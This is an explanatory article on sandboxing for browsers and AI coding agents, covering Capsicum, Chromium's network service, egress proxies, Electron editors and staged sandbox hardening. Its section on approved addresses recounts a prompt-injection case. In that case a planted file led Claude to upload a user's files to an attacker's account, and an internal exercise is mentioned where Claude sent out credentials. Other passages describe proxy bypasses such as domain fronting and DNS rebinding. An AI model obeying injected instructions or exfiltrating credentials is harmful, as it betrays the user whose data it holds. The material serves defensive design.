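Capsicum's limits still apply when a process starts another program, but they are usually too strict for this use. Bash finds `make` by its path, which capability mode doesn't allow. A launcher can instead pass the program as an open descriptor, but the program's file also specifies its loader by path, so the launcher has to start the loader itself.

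Watson and colleagues saw some promise in Plash, an older shell that keeps the user's rights but sandboxes each program it starts. For a command such as `gzip < report.txt > report.gz`, the shell can open both files and pass only those two descriptors. gzip wouldn't need to know about the sandbox. Models often write commands like this, so a harness could confine some of them very tightly. `make test` is different because the names of the files it needs are in the project's build instructions, not in the command.

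Another approach is to translate file paths. A developer who posted a proposal on FreeBSD's code-review site had experimented with libpreopen, a library that intercepts a program's calls to open files and redirects them to folders opened in advance. Graphical programs ran this way, even with access to the graphics processor. But the library had to intercept every relevant function, and it missed system calls that programs make directly, as Go programs do.

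The developer then moved the translation into the kernel and found a deeper flaw. Suppose the launcher maps /usr/local to one folder and /usr/local/bin to another. A program that opens /usr/local/bin/tool gets a file from the second folder. If the program instead opens /usr/local and then looks for bin/tool inside that directory, it gets a file from the first folder.

The proposal therefore drops the map. The launcher would build a complete directory tree with mounts, and the kernel would treat one descriptor for that tree as the root. This is close to what Bubblewrap does on Linux. The developer asked why anyone wouldn't just use jails, FreeBSD's older form of container, and conceded that the effort might not be worth it for existing programs alone. But the developer hoped it would let programmers adopt capabilities gradually while still using libraries that don't support them.

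### Coding agents on FreeBSD

People who run coding agents on FreeBSD can use jails today. wal.sh's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents with FreeBSD Jails* describes a set-up of two computers that cost under $400 in total. One is for the person in charge, and the other gives each agent identity its own jail. SSH connections between them work in only one direction. wal.sh's *Practical Agent Sandbox Configurations* records the commands for FreeBSD 15.0, as of June 2026. A jail suits ordinary tools better than capability mode does because programs inside it can still open files by name.

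Some developers have started to offer the other mechanisms to agents. *bsd.rs*, part of the ai_sandbox programming library, has settings for Capsicum and pledge, but Capsicum is disabled by default.

Researchers have also applied the idea of capabilities in the harness. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, in which the harness holds a set of capabilities for each session and the model holds none. Each capability is written Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is a kind of effect and φ is a test on the details of a request. The harness allows a tool call only if the call matches the effect and passes the test of at least one capability in the set. For file access, the test can require the path to be inside a given folder, whatever reason the model gives for the request.

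CapScope splits the text of a shell command into separate commands and tests the words of each one, so it can allow `make test` and refuse `curl`. It doesn't follow what `make` does next or check where a command redirects its output. It leaves both to the process sandbox, which on a developer's machine still has to confine programs that weren't written to use capabilities.

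## Why do browsers and agents send network traffic through a separate process?

Web pages and build tools need the network, but a direct connection would let a hijacked renderer or a malicious install script contact any server. Chromium's renderers therefore have no network connections of their own, and Claude Code's sandboxed commands have none that lead directly to the internet. Both send their requests to a trusted process outside the sandbox, which can refuse them. Chromium's process mainly checks which site a request comes from, while Claude Code's process checks the request's destination.

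### How a webmail page gets its messages

Chromium's *Life of a URLRequest* follows a request through the network service, the part of Chromium that connects to servers. On desktop computers it usually runs in its own process, although Chromium can run it inside the browser process to save memory. Suppose Ana has her webmail open at https://mail.example and the page needs her list of new messages:

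1. The browser process creates a loader factory, an object that accepts requests from a renderer, and gives the renderer a channel to it. It fills in settings that it doesn't trust a renderer to choose, including the page's origin (its scheme, host name and port).
2. The renderer sends the factory a description of the request, with the web address it needs and the origin it is acting for.
3. The network service compares that origin with the one the browser process set, and rejects the request if they don't match.
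4. The network service adds Ana's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep her logged in. It looks for a saved copy of the response and, if there is none, contacts the server.
5. It removes any cookies from the response and passes the rest to the renderer.

The comparison in the third step matters because a hijacked renderer can forge messages. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* explains this risk. If a hostile page at https://news.example took over its renderer, it could send requests that falsely give Ana's webmail as their origin, but the renderer's factory would still carry the news site's origin. Chromium locked the factory to one origin so that it would no longer have to trust the origin a renderer reports.

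The hostile page could still request the message list under its own name, because web pages routinely load images and scripts from other sites. The network service therefore also checks responses, and withholds sensitive types such as HTML and JSON when they come from another site, unless that site allows sharing. By default this check doesn't cover PNG images or generic binary files, so a site has to protect those itself. Chromium's developers also say they haven't finished protecting SameSite cookies, which are meant to be sent only with requests from the site that set them.

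None of these checks stops a page from sending data to a stranger, since a page may contact almost any public server. Chromium can allow this because a renderer normally holds one site's data and none of Ana's files, so it has little to leak.

### One site in each process

The origin check would protect much less if one renderer held pages from several sites. When Chrome launched, an advertisement from another site ran in the same process as the page around it. An attacker who took over that process could read both sites' data from its memory, and the browser process would have had to accept its requests for either site.

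Chromium now uses site isolation, which locks a renderer process to a single site. A site means a scheme and a registered domain name, so https://mail.example.com and https://www.example.com count as one. The browser process sets the lock before any content loads and never changes it. It can then refuse a renderer's requests for another site's cookies, passwords or stored files. Chromium's *Site Isolation* justifies the extra layer by assuming that attackers will sometimes bypass the browser engine's own rules for keeping sites apart.

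Site isolation needs extra processes, which use memory, so protection varies by device. Desktop versions isolate every site, even when this exceeds Chromium's usual process limit. On Android phones with at least 2 GB of memory, Chrome mainly isolates sites that people log in to. Other sites can share a process, and the browser process stops that process from reading the isolated sites' data. Android phones with less memory and Chrome for iOS have no site isolation, so the browser process can't rely on each renderer having only one site's data.

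### The network service needs a sandbox too

The network service reads data from any server a page contacts and handles cookies for every site. It is written in C++, so Chromium's rule against combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege means it should run in a sandbox. According to Chromium's source code, the network service is always sandboxed on macOS, but its sandbox is off by default on Linux.

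Sandboxing the network service on Windows has taken years. Harris (2021), in *Remove the non-LPAC sandbox code on Windows*, dropped a version based on restricted tokens in favour of a stricter form of AppContainer, which wasn't ready to ship. In late 2024 Google listed the Windows sandbox among Chrome's upcoming changes. Chromium's developers turned it on by default in late 2025, but Harris (2025), in *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"*, reversed this on 8 December. Experiments continued in early 2026, according to a quarterly summary from Chrome's security team (Chrome Security, 2026). By late 2026 Chromium's developers had removed the option to use the stricter AppContainer. On macOS they were tightening the existing sandbox, for example by stopping the network service from creating symbolic links.

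Attackers have reason to target a browser's network code. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-8530* describes a memory bug in Chrome's network code on Windows that could have let an attacker who had hijacked a renderer escape its sandbox. Google paid $43,000 for a report of another memory bug there, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 148 Update Patches 151 Vulnerabilities*.

A sandbox would help protect Ana's files from such an attack, but an attacker who controlled the network service would still have her cookies and a connection to send them over. The sandbox also wouldn't correct a faulty check. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-13868* describes a flaw in Chrome's network code on Android that let a hijacked renderer get around site isolation because Chrome didn't properly verify where some data came from.

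### One way out for a command

An egress proxy is a process outside the sandbox through which all of a command's permitted outgoing traffic must pass. Claude Code's sandbox uses one by default. Codex normally gives commands no network access, but users can turn on access and, with a separate setting, a proxy to restrict it. OpenAI warns that if they turn on access without the proxy, commands can connect to any server.

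On Linux, the harness first puts the command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. This also cuts the command off from the proxy, because the namespace has its own localhost. OpenAI solves this in Codex with a bridge made of three connections:

1. The command connects to a port on the sandbox's private localhost.
2. A relay inside the sandbox forwards the data through a Unix socket, which can connect processes in different network namespaces.
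3. A relay outside passes the data to the proxy's port on the real localhost.

Once the bridge is running, Codex's seccomp-bpf filter stops the command from creating new Unix sockets. This includes the connected pairs that the filter normally allows for tools such as `cargo clippy`, so those tools may fail. Claude Code's Linux sandbox needs a separate relay program called socat.

macOS has no network namespaces, so the harness uses Seatbelt to refuse every connection except one to the proxy's port. With a proxy on port 8080, the rule could look like this:

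```
(deny default)
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:8080"))
```

On both systems the harness sets environment variables that tell programs where to find the proxy. Unlike in Codex's first Windows sandbox, the kernel also blocks the direct route, so a program that ignores the variables gets an error. (On Windows, Codex now uses firewall rules for this.)

### A download and a refused upload

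Suppose Ana has allowed registry.npmjs.org, the main source of JavaScript packages, and Claude runs `npm install` in her project. npm finds the proxy's address in its environment, connects to it and sends this line:

```
CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443
```

The proxy finds the host on its allowlist, looks up the host's network address and connects. npm and the registry then use TLS, the protocol behind https, to set up an encrypted connection. The proxy forwards the encrypted bytes in both directions but can't read them, and npm downloads the package.

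Suppose the package contains a malicious install script. The script reads Ana's SSH key, which the default policy allows, and requests a connection to collect.example through the proxy. This host isn't on the allowlist, so Claude Code prompts Ana to allow or refuse the connection. She refuses, and the proxy doesn't connect. The script then tries to connect directly to the server's IP address, but the kernel blocks the connection, so the key stays on Ana's computer.

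The same script would be more likely to succeed with a host that Ana had already approved. It could use the attacker's account on registry.npmjs.org to publish a package containing her key. The proxy would receive the same CONNECT line as before and let the upload through. Anthropic warns of a similar risk with github.com, where anyone can open an account and receive files.

### Matching a host name

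Even checking only the destination is complicated. Codex's proxy distinguishes `*.example.com`, which covers subdomains such as api.example.com, from `**.example.com`, which also covers example.com itself. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it. By default, the proxy also blocks connections to addresses on the user's own computer and private network. Otherwise an attacker could register an ordinary-looking domain name and use it to direct the agent to, say, an unprotected database in Ana's office.

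Codex looks up each domain name before allowing it and refuses any that lead to a private address. However, in an attack called DNS rebinding, someone who controls a name's records can give a public address during the check and a private one moments later. OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" because fully preventing the attack would require the proxy to connect to the same address it checked. *Sandlock* does this by looking up every permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeping the results. As a result, it can't support wildcards, because it can't look up every possible subdomain in advance, and a server that changes its address during a long command could become unreachable.

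The site a program names to the proxy may also differ from the site it reaches. Large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same machines. In domain fronting, a program names an approved site to the proxy, connects to such a machine, and then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This works only if the hosting company's machines accept the mismatch. Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code in the sandbox could use this method to reach hosts outside the allowlist, as Anthropic acknowledges.

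### What each broker can check

Chromium's network service can make finer decisions than an agent's proxy, largely because it sends the requests itself. It encrypts each request and decrypts each response, so it can read both. When an agent runs npm, npm does its own encryption, and the proxy only forwards the encrypted data.

| | Chromium's network service | Claude Code's built-in proxy |
|---|---|---|
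| Source of a request | A renderer, usually locked to one site | Any program in the sandbox |
| Destination | The full web address | A host name and port |
| Contents | Readable | Encrypted for https |
| Login details | Cookies that the service adds | Whatever the program supplies |
| Permitted destinations | Almost any public server | Approved hosts |

Chromium also has some information about a request's purpose. The browser process handles page loads, and a renderer labels its other requests as images, scripts and so on. A hijacked renderer could mislabel a request, but it couldn't change the origin that the browser process had set. An agent's proxy has no equivalent of that origin. A package manager, a test and a malicious script all run as parts of the same command, and the proxy can't distinguish their connections to an approved host.

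### Files that left through an approved address

Someone outside Anthropic found a serious version of this problem in Claude Cowork. The network allowlist for Cowork's virtual machine included api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Claude. Anthropic couldn't remove the address because Cowork doesn't work without it.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret code that identifies an account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to send them to Anthropic's file-storage service. The proxy let the traffic through because api.anthropic.com was on its list. The files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

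Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. The virtual machine exposed only the folder the user had picked, and the proxy allowed only approved hosts. The mistake was treating the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Anthropic now describes an entry on the list as a grant of capabilities, because approving a host also approves everything a program can do through it. Approving api.anthropic.com had therefore allowed programs to upload files to anyone's account.

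To fix this, Anthropic put a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to its API. Each virtual machine gets its own temporary credential, called a session token, and the new proxy passes only requests that carry that token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program with a valid key. Only the virtual machine has the information that a request came from this user's session. The fix gives Cowork's proxy something like Chromium's origin lock, because the proxy can now check on whose behalf a request is made as well as where it goes.

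The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who gained superuser rights there could probably disable it. It also depends on Anthropic controlling both the service and the token. To do the same for GitHub, a proxy would need to recognise GitHub's credentials and distinguish Ana's account from an attacker's, and every other approved service would need similar rules.

### Decrypting the traffic

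A proxy can read encrypted traffic if the programs in the sandbox accept it as the server. The harness creates a certificate authority, which signs certificates that identify servers, and configures those programs to trust it. When npm connects to registry.npmjs.org, the proxy presents a certificate for that name signed by this authority, decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection.

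The proxy can now apply narrower rules. Sandlock can restrict requests by host, path and method, which distinguishes reading data from sending it. A rule could let npm download packages with GET but refuse PUT, which npm uses to publish them. This would stop the install script from publishing Ana's key. A decrypting proxy can also detect domain fronting by comparing the site named inside the connection with the one the program asked for.

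Restricting which HTTP methods a program can use doesn't stop every leak. A program can put a secret in the address of a GET request, and some approved services may let an attacker see which addresses programs have requested.

Decryption also causes problems for programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities, because they reject the proxy's certificate until someone changes their settings. The proxy handles passwords and private source code in readable form, so a bug in it could expose them. It also has to parse data from hostile programs and servers while running outside the sandbox. Chromium's network service has had the same problem on Windows, and its developers have spent years trying to sandbox it.

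Claude Code lets users supply their own decrypting proxy, and Sandlock decrypts traffic only if the user asks it to. This caution seems reasonable, since Anthropic reports that widely used components such as virtual machines and seccomp held up well across its products, and that the part that failed was the allowlist proxy it had written itself.

### Keeping credentials outside

A credential that never enters the sandbox can't be stolen from it. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude sent an employee's Amazon credentials to an outside address, which was possible only because it could read the file containing them. Cowork instead keeps the user's login in the operating system's protected store on the real computer. The virtual machine gets only a session token, which has fewer rights and can be cancelled by Anthropic without logging the user out.

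For other services, a proxy can add the credential to outgoing requests, as with Claude Code's masked credential files. Suppose Ana's project needs packages from her company's private registry. npm sends a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real password if the request is going to that registry. Chromium's network service similarly adds cookies that the renderer can't read.

Each service needs its own set-up, and with https the proxy has to decrypt a request before it can insert a password. A hijacked command can also use the credential without having a copy of it. If Ana's password lets her delete packages from the registry, a malicious script can send a delete request with the placeholder, and the proxy will add the password. A credential with fewer rights, such as Cowork's session token, limits this damage.

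This method wouldn't have prevented the Cowork theft, because the attacker supplied the key and wanted the user's files. A proxy has to protect the user's credentials and also reject unfamiliar ones.

### Working offline

Cutting off the network removes most of these problems, and Codex does this by default. This works well for editing code and running tests that need no outside service. But developers often need to download a new package or read a current manual page. If a command fails because it can't reach the network, and the user lets it rerun outside the sandbox, the command has far more access than a proxy would have given it.

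OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in two phases. The set-up phase installs the project's packages, with network access and any secrets they require. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works in the second phase, by default without a network. If the model reads an attacker's text during this phase, it can't send out the secrets because they are no longer there. But package scripts run during set-up, when both the secrets and the network are available, so a malicious package could still steal the secrets. The user also has to list the packages in advance.

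Codex can search the web even when the commands it runs have no network access. By default, its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This prevents an attacker from writing a page for one particular user and having Codex read it moments later, although an indexed page can still contain a prompt injection. The index may also lack very recent pages.

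Sandlock can split a single task into stages, each with its own limits, and connect them with pipes. One stage might read Ana's private files without network access, while another contacts an outside service without access to those files. The kernel enforces the separation, but whoever writes the stages has to decide what goes through the pipe. If the first stage summarises a private file for the second, the second can send that summary outside the computer.

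## Do coding editors built on Electron inherit Chromium's sandbox?

Many developers use coding agents inside editors built on Electron, a framework for making desktop apps with web technology that includes a copy of Chromium. Two such editors are Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and Cursor, which is based on VS Code's source code. Both inherit Chromium's sandbox, but only for the windows the user sees. The agent's commands start in other processes, which that sandbox doesn't cover, so the makers of both editors have added a second sandbox for commands.

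### A browser engine joined to Node.js

Electron combines Chromium, which draws an app's windows, with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node.js lets a script read files and start programs with all the user's permissions. For a long time, Electron let the code in a window call Node.js directly. *Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing* (Pasero, 2022) gives the example of a short web page that displays "Hello World" and also writes a file to the disk.

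An attacker who gets a script into a window with Node.js, perhaps through a document preview that fails to remove it, can reach the user's files without exploiting a memory bug. Pasero acknowledges that attackers had been able to run Node.js code from VS Code's windows.

An Electron app has one main process that starts the app and opens its windows, plus a renderer process for each window. It can also have utility processes for background work. Chromium uses the same name for sandboxed helpers such as its audio service, but Electron's utility processes can run Node.js with the user's full rights.

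According to Electron's *Process Sandboxing*, renderers have run in Chromium's sandbox by default since version 20, released in 2022. A sandboxed renderer has no Node.js. App developers can still disable the sandbox directly or, perhaps unintentionally, by enabling Node.js for a window. Electron's *Breach to Barrier* notes that the sandbox has been available since version 1, but that many older apps may still contain a setting that disables it.

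A sandboxed window still has to save files and change settings, so Electron runs a preload script before the page's own code. The script can send messages to the main process, which acts as a broker, and it gives the page a few chosen functions for doing so. The preload script has more rights than the page, and Electron warns that the page may gain access to those rights unless the app keeps the script's environment separate from the page's.

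### Moving Node.js out of VS Code's windows

Pasero's team began preparing VS Code for the sandbox in early 2020 and planned to finish in early 2023. At the start, the renderer read and wrote files itself and started most of the editor's other processes. The team had already made a version of VS Code that ran in a browser and another that edited files on a remote computer, so it had some practice in separating the editor's window from tasks such as accessing files and starting processes.

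Everything that needed Node.js had to leave the renderer:

| Job | Where it ran by late 2022 |
|---|---|
| Writing files | The main process, at the window's request |
| Terminals and watching files for changes | Children of the shared process, which serves all windows |
| Search, debugging and build tasks | The extension host or its children |
| Extensions | The extension host, now a utility process |

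The extension host was probably the hardest to move. Each window has its own, which runs add-ons, many by outside developers, that rely on full access to Node.js and can start any number of programs. Electron had no suitable process for this, so the team wrote the utility process and contributed it to Electron.

Sending all this work through the main process would have made the editor slow to respond, because that process also handles the keyboard and mouse. The team instead used message ports, which are direct channels between two processes and work even in a sandboxed renderer. The main process delivers one end of the channel to the window and is not involved after that.

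The developers also added an automatic check that failed the build if code meant for a sandboxed window relied on Node.js. They could therefore convert the editor piece by piece while releasing a new version every month. They first turned the sandbox on in Insiders, VS Code's test edition.

This work took powers away from the window but left extensions with the same rights as before. The window can also still send requests to those more powerful processes. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* (2025) describes a flaw from April 2024 in how VS Code displayed Jupyter notebooks, files that mix code, text and results. A malicious notebook could run a script in its view, and the researcher found a way to use that script to run any code on the computer. The attack worked even though VS Code's renderers were sandboxed, and it worked in Restricted Mode, which is meant for projects the user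 doesn't trust.

### From the chat panel to the shell

Suppose Ana asks the Copilot agent in VS Code to run her project's tests:

1. She types the request in the chat panel, which is part of a sandboxed renderer.
2. The renderer sends her request to the Agent Host, a utility process that manages agents. **Chromium's sandbox stops applying here.**
3. The harness, which runs in or under the Agent Host, sends the conversation to the model. The model replies with the name of a tool, `run_in_terminal`, and the command `npm test`.
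4. The harness checks the arguments and starts a process for the command, as VS Code (2026) explains.
5. npm starts Node.js and the tests. Without a second sandbox, they all have Ana's full rights.
6. The harness collects the output and sends it to the model, and the chat panel displays the result.

The Agent Host is new, and VS Code previously ran its local harness in each window's extension host, so closing the window stopped the agent (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026, *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions*). On that older route, Ana's request went from the chat panel to the extension host, which ran the command in a terminal. Chromium's sandbox stopped applying when the request reached the extension host, which, like the Agent Host, isn't sandboxed. The older harness will remain available until February 2027, according to VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*.

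Cursor's agent has also relied on the extension host. In *Cursor Extension Host Crashes on macOS 26.2*, a user reports that the agent stopped responding at "planning next moves" whenever this process crashed.

With the Agent Host, Ana can close the project window while her tests are running, and the command continues after the renderer that requested it has exited, as long as VS Code stays open. She can also control an agent on another computer from an ordinary browser tab. The tab runs in the browser's sandbox on her computer, but the command runs on the other computer with whatever rights the agent has there.

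Editors also start some programs without a request from the user or the model. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63093* describes a flaw in Cursor 3.2.16 for Windows. If a project's top folder contained a malicious file named git.exe, Cursor ran it when the developer opened the project and again at regular intervals. A sandbox around the agent's commands probably wouldn't have stopped this, because the editor itself started the program.

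### Cursor's sandbox for commands

Cursor introduced its command sandbox on macOS with version 2.0 in October 2025. Users had been listing commands that the agent could run without asking, and Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that these lists gave the agent too much freedom. Listing zsh, a shell, lets the agent run almost any command. Even `find`, which searches for files, can delete them or start other programs.

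The announcement accurately describes Seatbelt as a strong kernel feature that Chrome and Apple's applications also use, but Cursor's rules are much looser than a renderer's. A command can read most of the disk and write to the workspace and /tmp. It can't use the network or open files that the user has listed in .cursorignore.

Cursor now applies the sandbox by default on Linux and Windows too, according to Cursor's *Terminal*. On Linux, it uses Landlock and user namespaces and falls back to Bubblewrap, while Codex uses the reverse order. On Windows, commands run inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If a Linux kernel is too old for the sandbox, Cursor asks the user to approve commands instead.

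The lists of approved commands still exist, and commands on them skip the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Cursor offers to add the command to the list, so one click can create a permanent exception. This brings back some of the problem the sandbox was supposed to solve.

Users who turn on network access get a default list of about a hundred permitted domains. The list includes github.com and several cloud-storage services, so Ana's files could still leak through a permitted domain, as in the previous section.

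### VS Code's sandbox for commands

VS Code's version is less finished; *Manage approvals and permissions* labels it a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* reports that Copilot's local sandbox uses Microsoft's MXC, which relies on Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux and a process container on Windows. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* adds that the Windows version needs a recent release of Windows 11.

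In a Copilot session, the sandbox covers shell commands and everything they start. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says the sandbox can also cover some tool servers that the session starts, but not the agent's built-in file tools. Turning on the sandbox doesn't block outgoing network connections, which users have to restrict separately. File limits can protect Ana's SSH key, but a hostile test has to be able to read the project, so with the default network setting it could still send her company's source code to a stranger.

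The sandbox also affects when VS Code asks for approval. Ana can write a rule that makes the agent ask before it runs `del`, which deletes files. But in a Copilot session, the harness may approve a sandboxed command before checking her rules, so `del` could run without a prompt. The sandbox would still limit which files `del` could delete, but it normally allows deleting files in her project.

GitHub's Copilot app handles sandbox failures more strictly than Claude Code does by default. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the shell doesn't start if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

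Zed doesn't use Electron, yet its developers also had to build a sandbox for the agent's commands. When a command needs more access, the agent has to tell the user which permissions it is requesting and why. The agent can't request permission to write to .git, because it could put scripts there that later run outside the sandbox.

### Old versions of Chromium

The sandbox around an editor's window is only as secure as the copy of Chromium that ships with the editor. Google can send security fixes straight to Chrome's users, but Electron's developers can't update other companies' apps. A fix usually has to go from Chromium to Electron, then to VS Code, and then to editors derived from it, such as Cursor and Windsurf.

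In October 2025, OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* counted at least 94 publicly known flaws in the version of Chromium that Cursor and Windsurf were using. The security company's researchers tested one of them, a bug in the JavaScript engine that a function with about 40,000 arguments could trigger. A link opened Cursor and gave the agent a prompt that sent the editor's built-in browser to the attacker's page, which crashed the renderer. The same attack failed on the current version of VS Code, so the delay in updating Chromium came from the derived editors rather than from Electron itself.

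OX Security argued that an attacker could turn this bug into a way to run code, but it demonstrated only the crash. Code running in a sandboxed renderer would need a second flaw to reach the user's files. The old Chromium versions may have contained one. OX Security's *The Curse of the Fork* lists a Windows sandbox escape that attackers had already used against Chrome, although it says that a browser flaw may not work in a desktop app.

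Cursor first replied that its security programme didn't cover users crashing their own editor. Windsurf hadn't replied when OX Security published its findings, but KomodoSec (2025) noted later that month that Windsurf's release notes listed a newer version of Chromium. Cursor's security team then responded in a thread started by vndre (2025), *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The team promised fixes by the end of October and said that any realistic attack would need the user to do something, such as follow a link or approve an action. That is weak reassurance, because users often approve prompts without much thought.

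Cursor did move to Chromium 138 afterwards, and users' reports allow some later comparisons:

| Date | Chromium in Cursor | Newer version available |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 132 | 138, without the flaw OX Security tested |
| Early 2026 | 142 | 144, in Chrome |
| June 2026 | 144 | 148, in Electron 42 |
| July 2026 | 144 | 150, in Electron 43 |

The gap had narrowed considerably by early 2026 but widened again by July. *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?* provides the early 2026 figures, and SFR gives Cursor's June version in *Window.print() crashes cursor*.

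In *Please bump the underlying VS Code Extension API / Electron version*, the thread with the July comparison, Cursor's staff said they follow the version of Electron that VS Code uses because each upgrade can introduce bugs, which VS Code's developers will encounter first. Cursor once had to undo a direct move to Electron 42. The staff also said they continuously add security fixes to the older version. If so, fewer known flaws remain than you would expect from the version numbers.

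Adding Chromium's fixes becomes harder once Electron's developers stop supporting a version. They support only the three newest major versions, as Electron's release notes (2026) show, so Electron 40, which Cursor was using in July, probably lost support when Electron 43 came out. After that, Cursor would itself have had to add the fixes to Electron 40.

On 13 October 2026, a user pointed out that Cursor was still based on VS Code 1.128. Microsoft released version 1.143 eight days later, according to VS Code's blog. VS Code was by then publishing a new version every week, so the gap was smaller than it sounds. Cursor's staff said they were gradually moving closer to the current version but wouldn't give a date.

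A derived editor can fix a serious flaw before it does a full upgrade. VSCodium, a version of VS Code with few changes, released an update in 2026 with a fix for a single Chromium bug, as Linux Compatible's *VSCodium 1.109.41146* reports. Cursor's developers have changed much more of the editor, so upgrades are probably more work for them. Cursor's command sandbox can't make up for a late fix, because an attacker who broke out of the editor's window would have the user's full rights without running a command through the agent.

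## How do sandboxes become stricter without breaking the programs inside?

Tightening a sandbox can break the program inside it, much as a Chromium upgrade can break Cursor, whose developers delay upgrades for that reason. In their design document for Chromium's macOS sandbox, kerrnel and rsesek distinguish two risks. Compatibility risk is the chance that the sandbox blocks something the program needs, for example because Apple has changed which files a system library reads. Security risk is the chance that an attacker takes over Chromium through something dangerous that the sandbox allows. A looser sandbox lowers the compatibility risk and raises the security risk.

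### Chromium's two macOS designs

A renderer uses macOS's own libraries to draw a page, and Apple doesn't document which resources those libraries need. Chromium's original design worked around this by starting each process without a sandbox, according to its design notes. The process "warmed up" by calling the troublesome system functions, which loaded shared libraries and colour profiles from the disk. It then applied its Seatbelt profile before reading any web content, and could keep using whatever it had already opened.

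Warming up lowered the compatibility risk, but it left Chromium's developers unsure which resources a process held when its limits took effect. System functions collected these resources during the warm-up, and the set changed with every macOS update. A new version of macOS could therefore give a hijacked renderer more to attack without any change to Chromium's code, and the developers might not notice. Some compatibility problems also remained, because a function could still need a new resource after the warm-up.

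The replacement design has no warm-up. The developers listed the files, system services and other resources that each type of process may use, and checked whether each was safe to allow. As the macOS section described, a helper program applies the sandbox profile before it loads the rest of Chromium. The order matters because many Apple libraries run start-up code as soon as they load, and some of that code opens files or connections to system services and keeps them open. If the helper loaded those libraries first, they could open these resources before the sandbox restrictions applied, as they did during the old warm-up.

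kerrnel and rsesek deliberately accepted more compatibility risk in exchange. If Apple changes a library, a Chromium feature may fail until someone adds a rule, but the developers can now check exactly what they allow on each new version of macOS. They write that the design "eliminates security risk". That is true at most of the unsandboxed warm-up, since any service on the list could still have a bug.

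They also switched processes in stages, keeping the old sandbox code for process types that hadn't moved yet. The project would count as a success only when every type had moved in the stable version without losing features. In July 2017, kerrnel and rsesek still described the warm-up as current practice. The January 2025 version of their document lists only the graphics process as still using the old design.

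Chromium's developers also changed the Linux sandbox gradually. They switched to user namespaces in version 43 but kept the setuid helper for older kernels. In version 44, Chromium began giving certain processes their own process namespace. Users can open chrome://sandbox to see which layers are protecting their renderers.

### Ten months to extend one block on Windows

Chrome took about two years to extend its block on win32k calls, the Windows system calls for windows and graphics, to renderers. Plug-ins such as Flash could still make these calls in July 2015, when a breach at the surveillance company Hacking Team exposed a working attack on Chrome that took over Flash and then escaped the sandbox through a win32k bug. Forshaw (2016), a researcher at Project Zero, decided to extend the block to plug-ins.

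Forshaw first listed the Windows functions that Flash and Chrome's PDF viewer were built to call, then ran both programs under a debugger to find the rest. Almost all the calls looked up fonts. He changed the PDF viewer's font code himself, but he had no access to Flash's source code, so he needed Adobe's help.

Everything seemed to work until Forshaw tried copy-protected video. Flash loaded the copy-protection functions only when a video required them, and he hadn't played such a video during his analysis. Chrome now forwards calls to these functions to another process that doesn't have the block.

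Testing the change on real users took longer than writing it. Google can remotely turn on an experimental feature for a random group of Chrome users who have agreed to share statistics. It then compares their crashes, hangs and start-up times with those of a control group. Google usually runs these trials on Chrome's test versions, so a mistake doesn't reach most users.

The trial revealed extra crashes on Windows 8.1 and earlier that the team couldn't trace. Forshaw thought the likely cause was antivirus software and other programs that insert their own code into Chrome's processes. On Windows 10, Chrome became slightly more stable if anything, so Google released the block there first:

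| Stage | Who got the block | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Field trials | Random groups, mostly on test versions | Google could do it remotely |
| Chrome 54, late 2016 | Windows 10 users | Google could do it remotely |
| Chrome 56, planned for January 2017 | Windows 10 users | Only with a command-line option that also removed the renderers' block |

The work took almost ten months from first patch to last. Soon after its release, the block stopped the sandbox escape in an attack already in use against Chrome users.

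Mozilla had similar trouble with Firefox. Its developers thought they had moved every win32k call out of the processes that display web pages, but their test suite crashed on text in some languages. Firefox relied on Windows to find line breaks in Thai, Lao, Tibetan and Khmer, and Windows used win32k to do so. The developers moved line breaking to another process and stored the results for speed. Mozilla also withdrew its block on win32k calls from its test edition once, after tabs broke on at least Windows 8.1. It shipped the block in Firefox 100, initially for newer versions of Windows 10.

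### Software that other companies put inside the browser

Google can't rewrite antivirus programs that insert code into Chrome the way it can rewrite its own font code, so it gave their makers time to change them. Chromium Blog (2017) announced that Chrome 66 would warn users about the inserted code and that Chrome 69 would block it, unless blocking prevented Chrome from starting. Chrome 72 would remove that exception in January 2019. The changes would not affect accessibility tools, software for typing languages such as Chinese, or code signed by Microsoft.

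Companies that depend on incompatible software can sometimes turn off a single restriction. Microsoft's Chromium-based Edge browser has a policy that removes AppContainer from its renderers. Microsoft's *Enable renderer in app container* tells administrators to use the policy only if third-party software must run inside the renderers. Chrome has a similar policy, according to Tenable's *2.30 Ensure 'Enable Renderer App Container' Is Enabled*.

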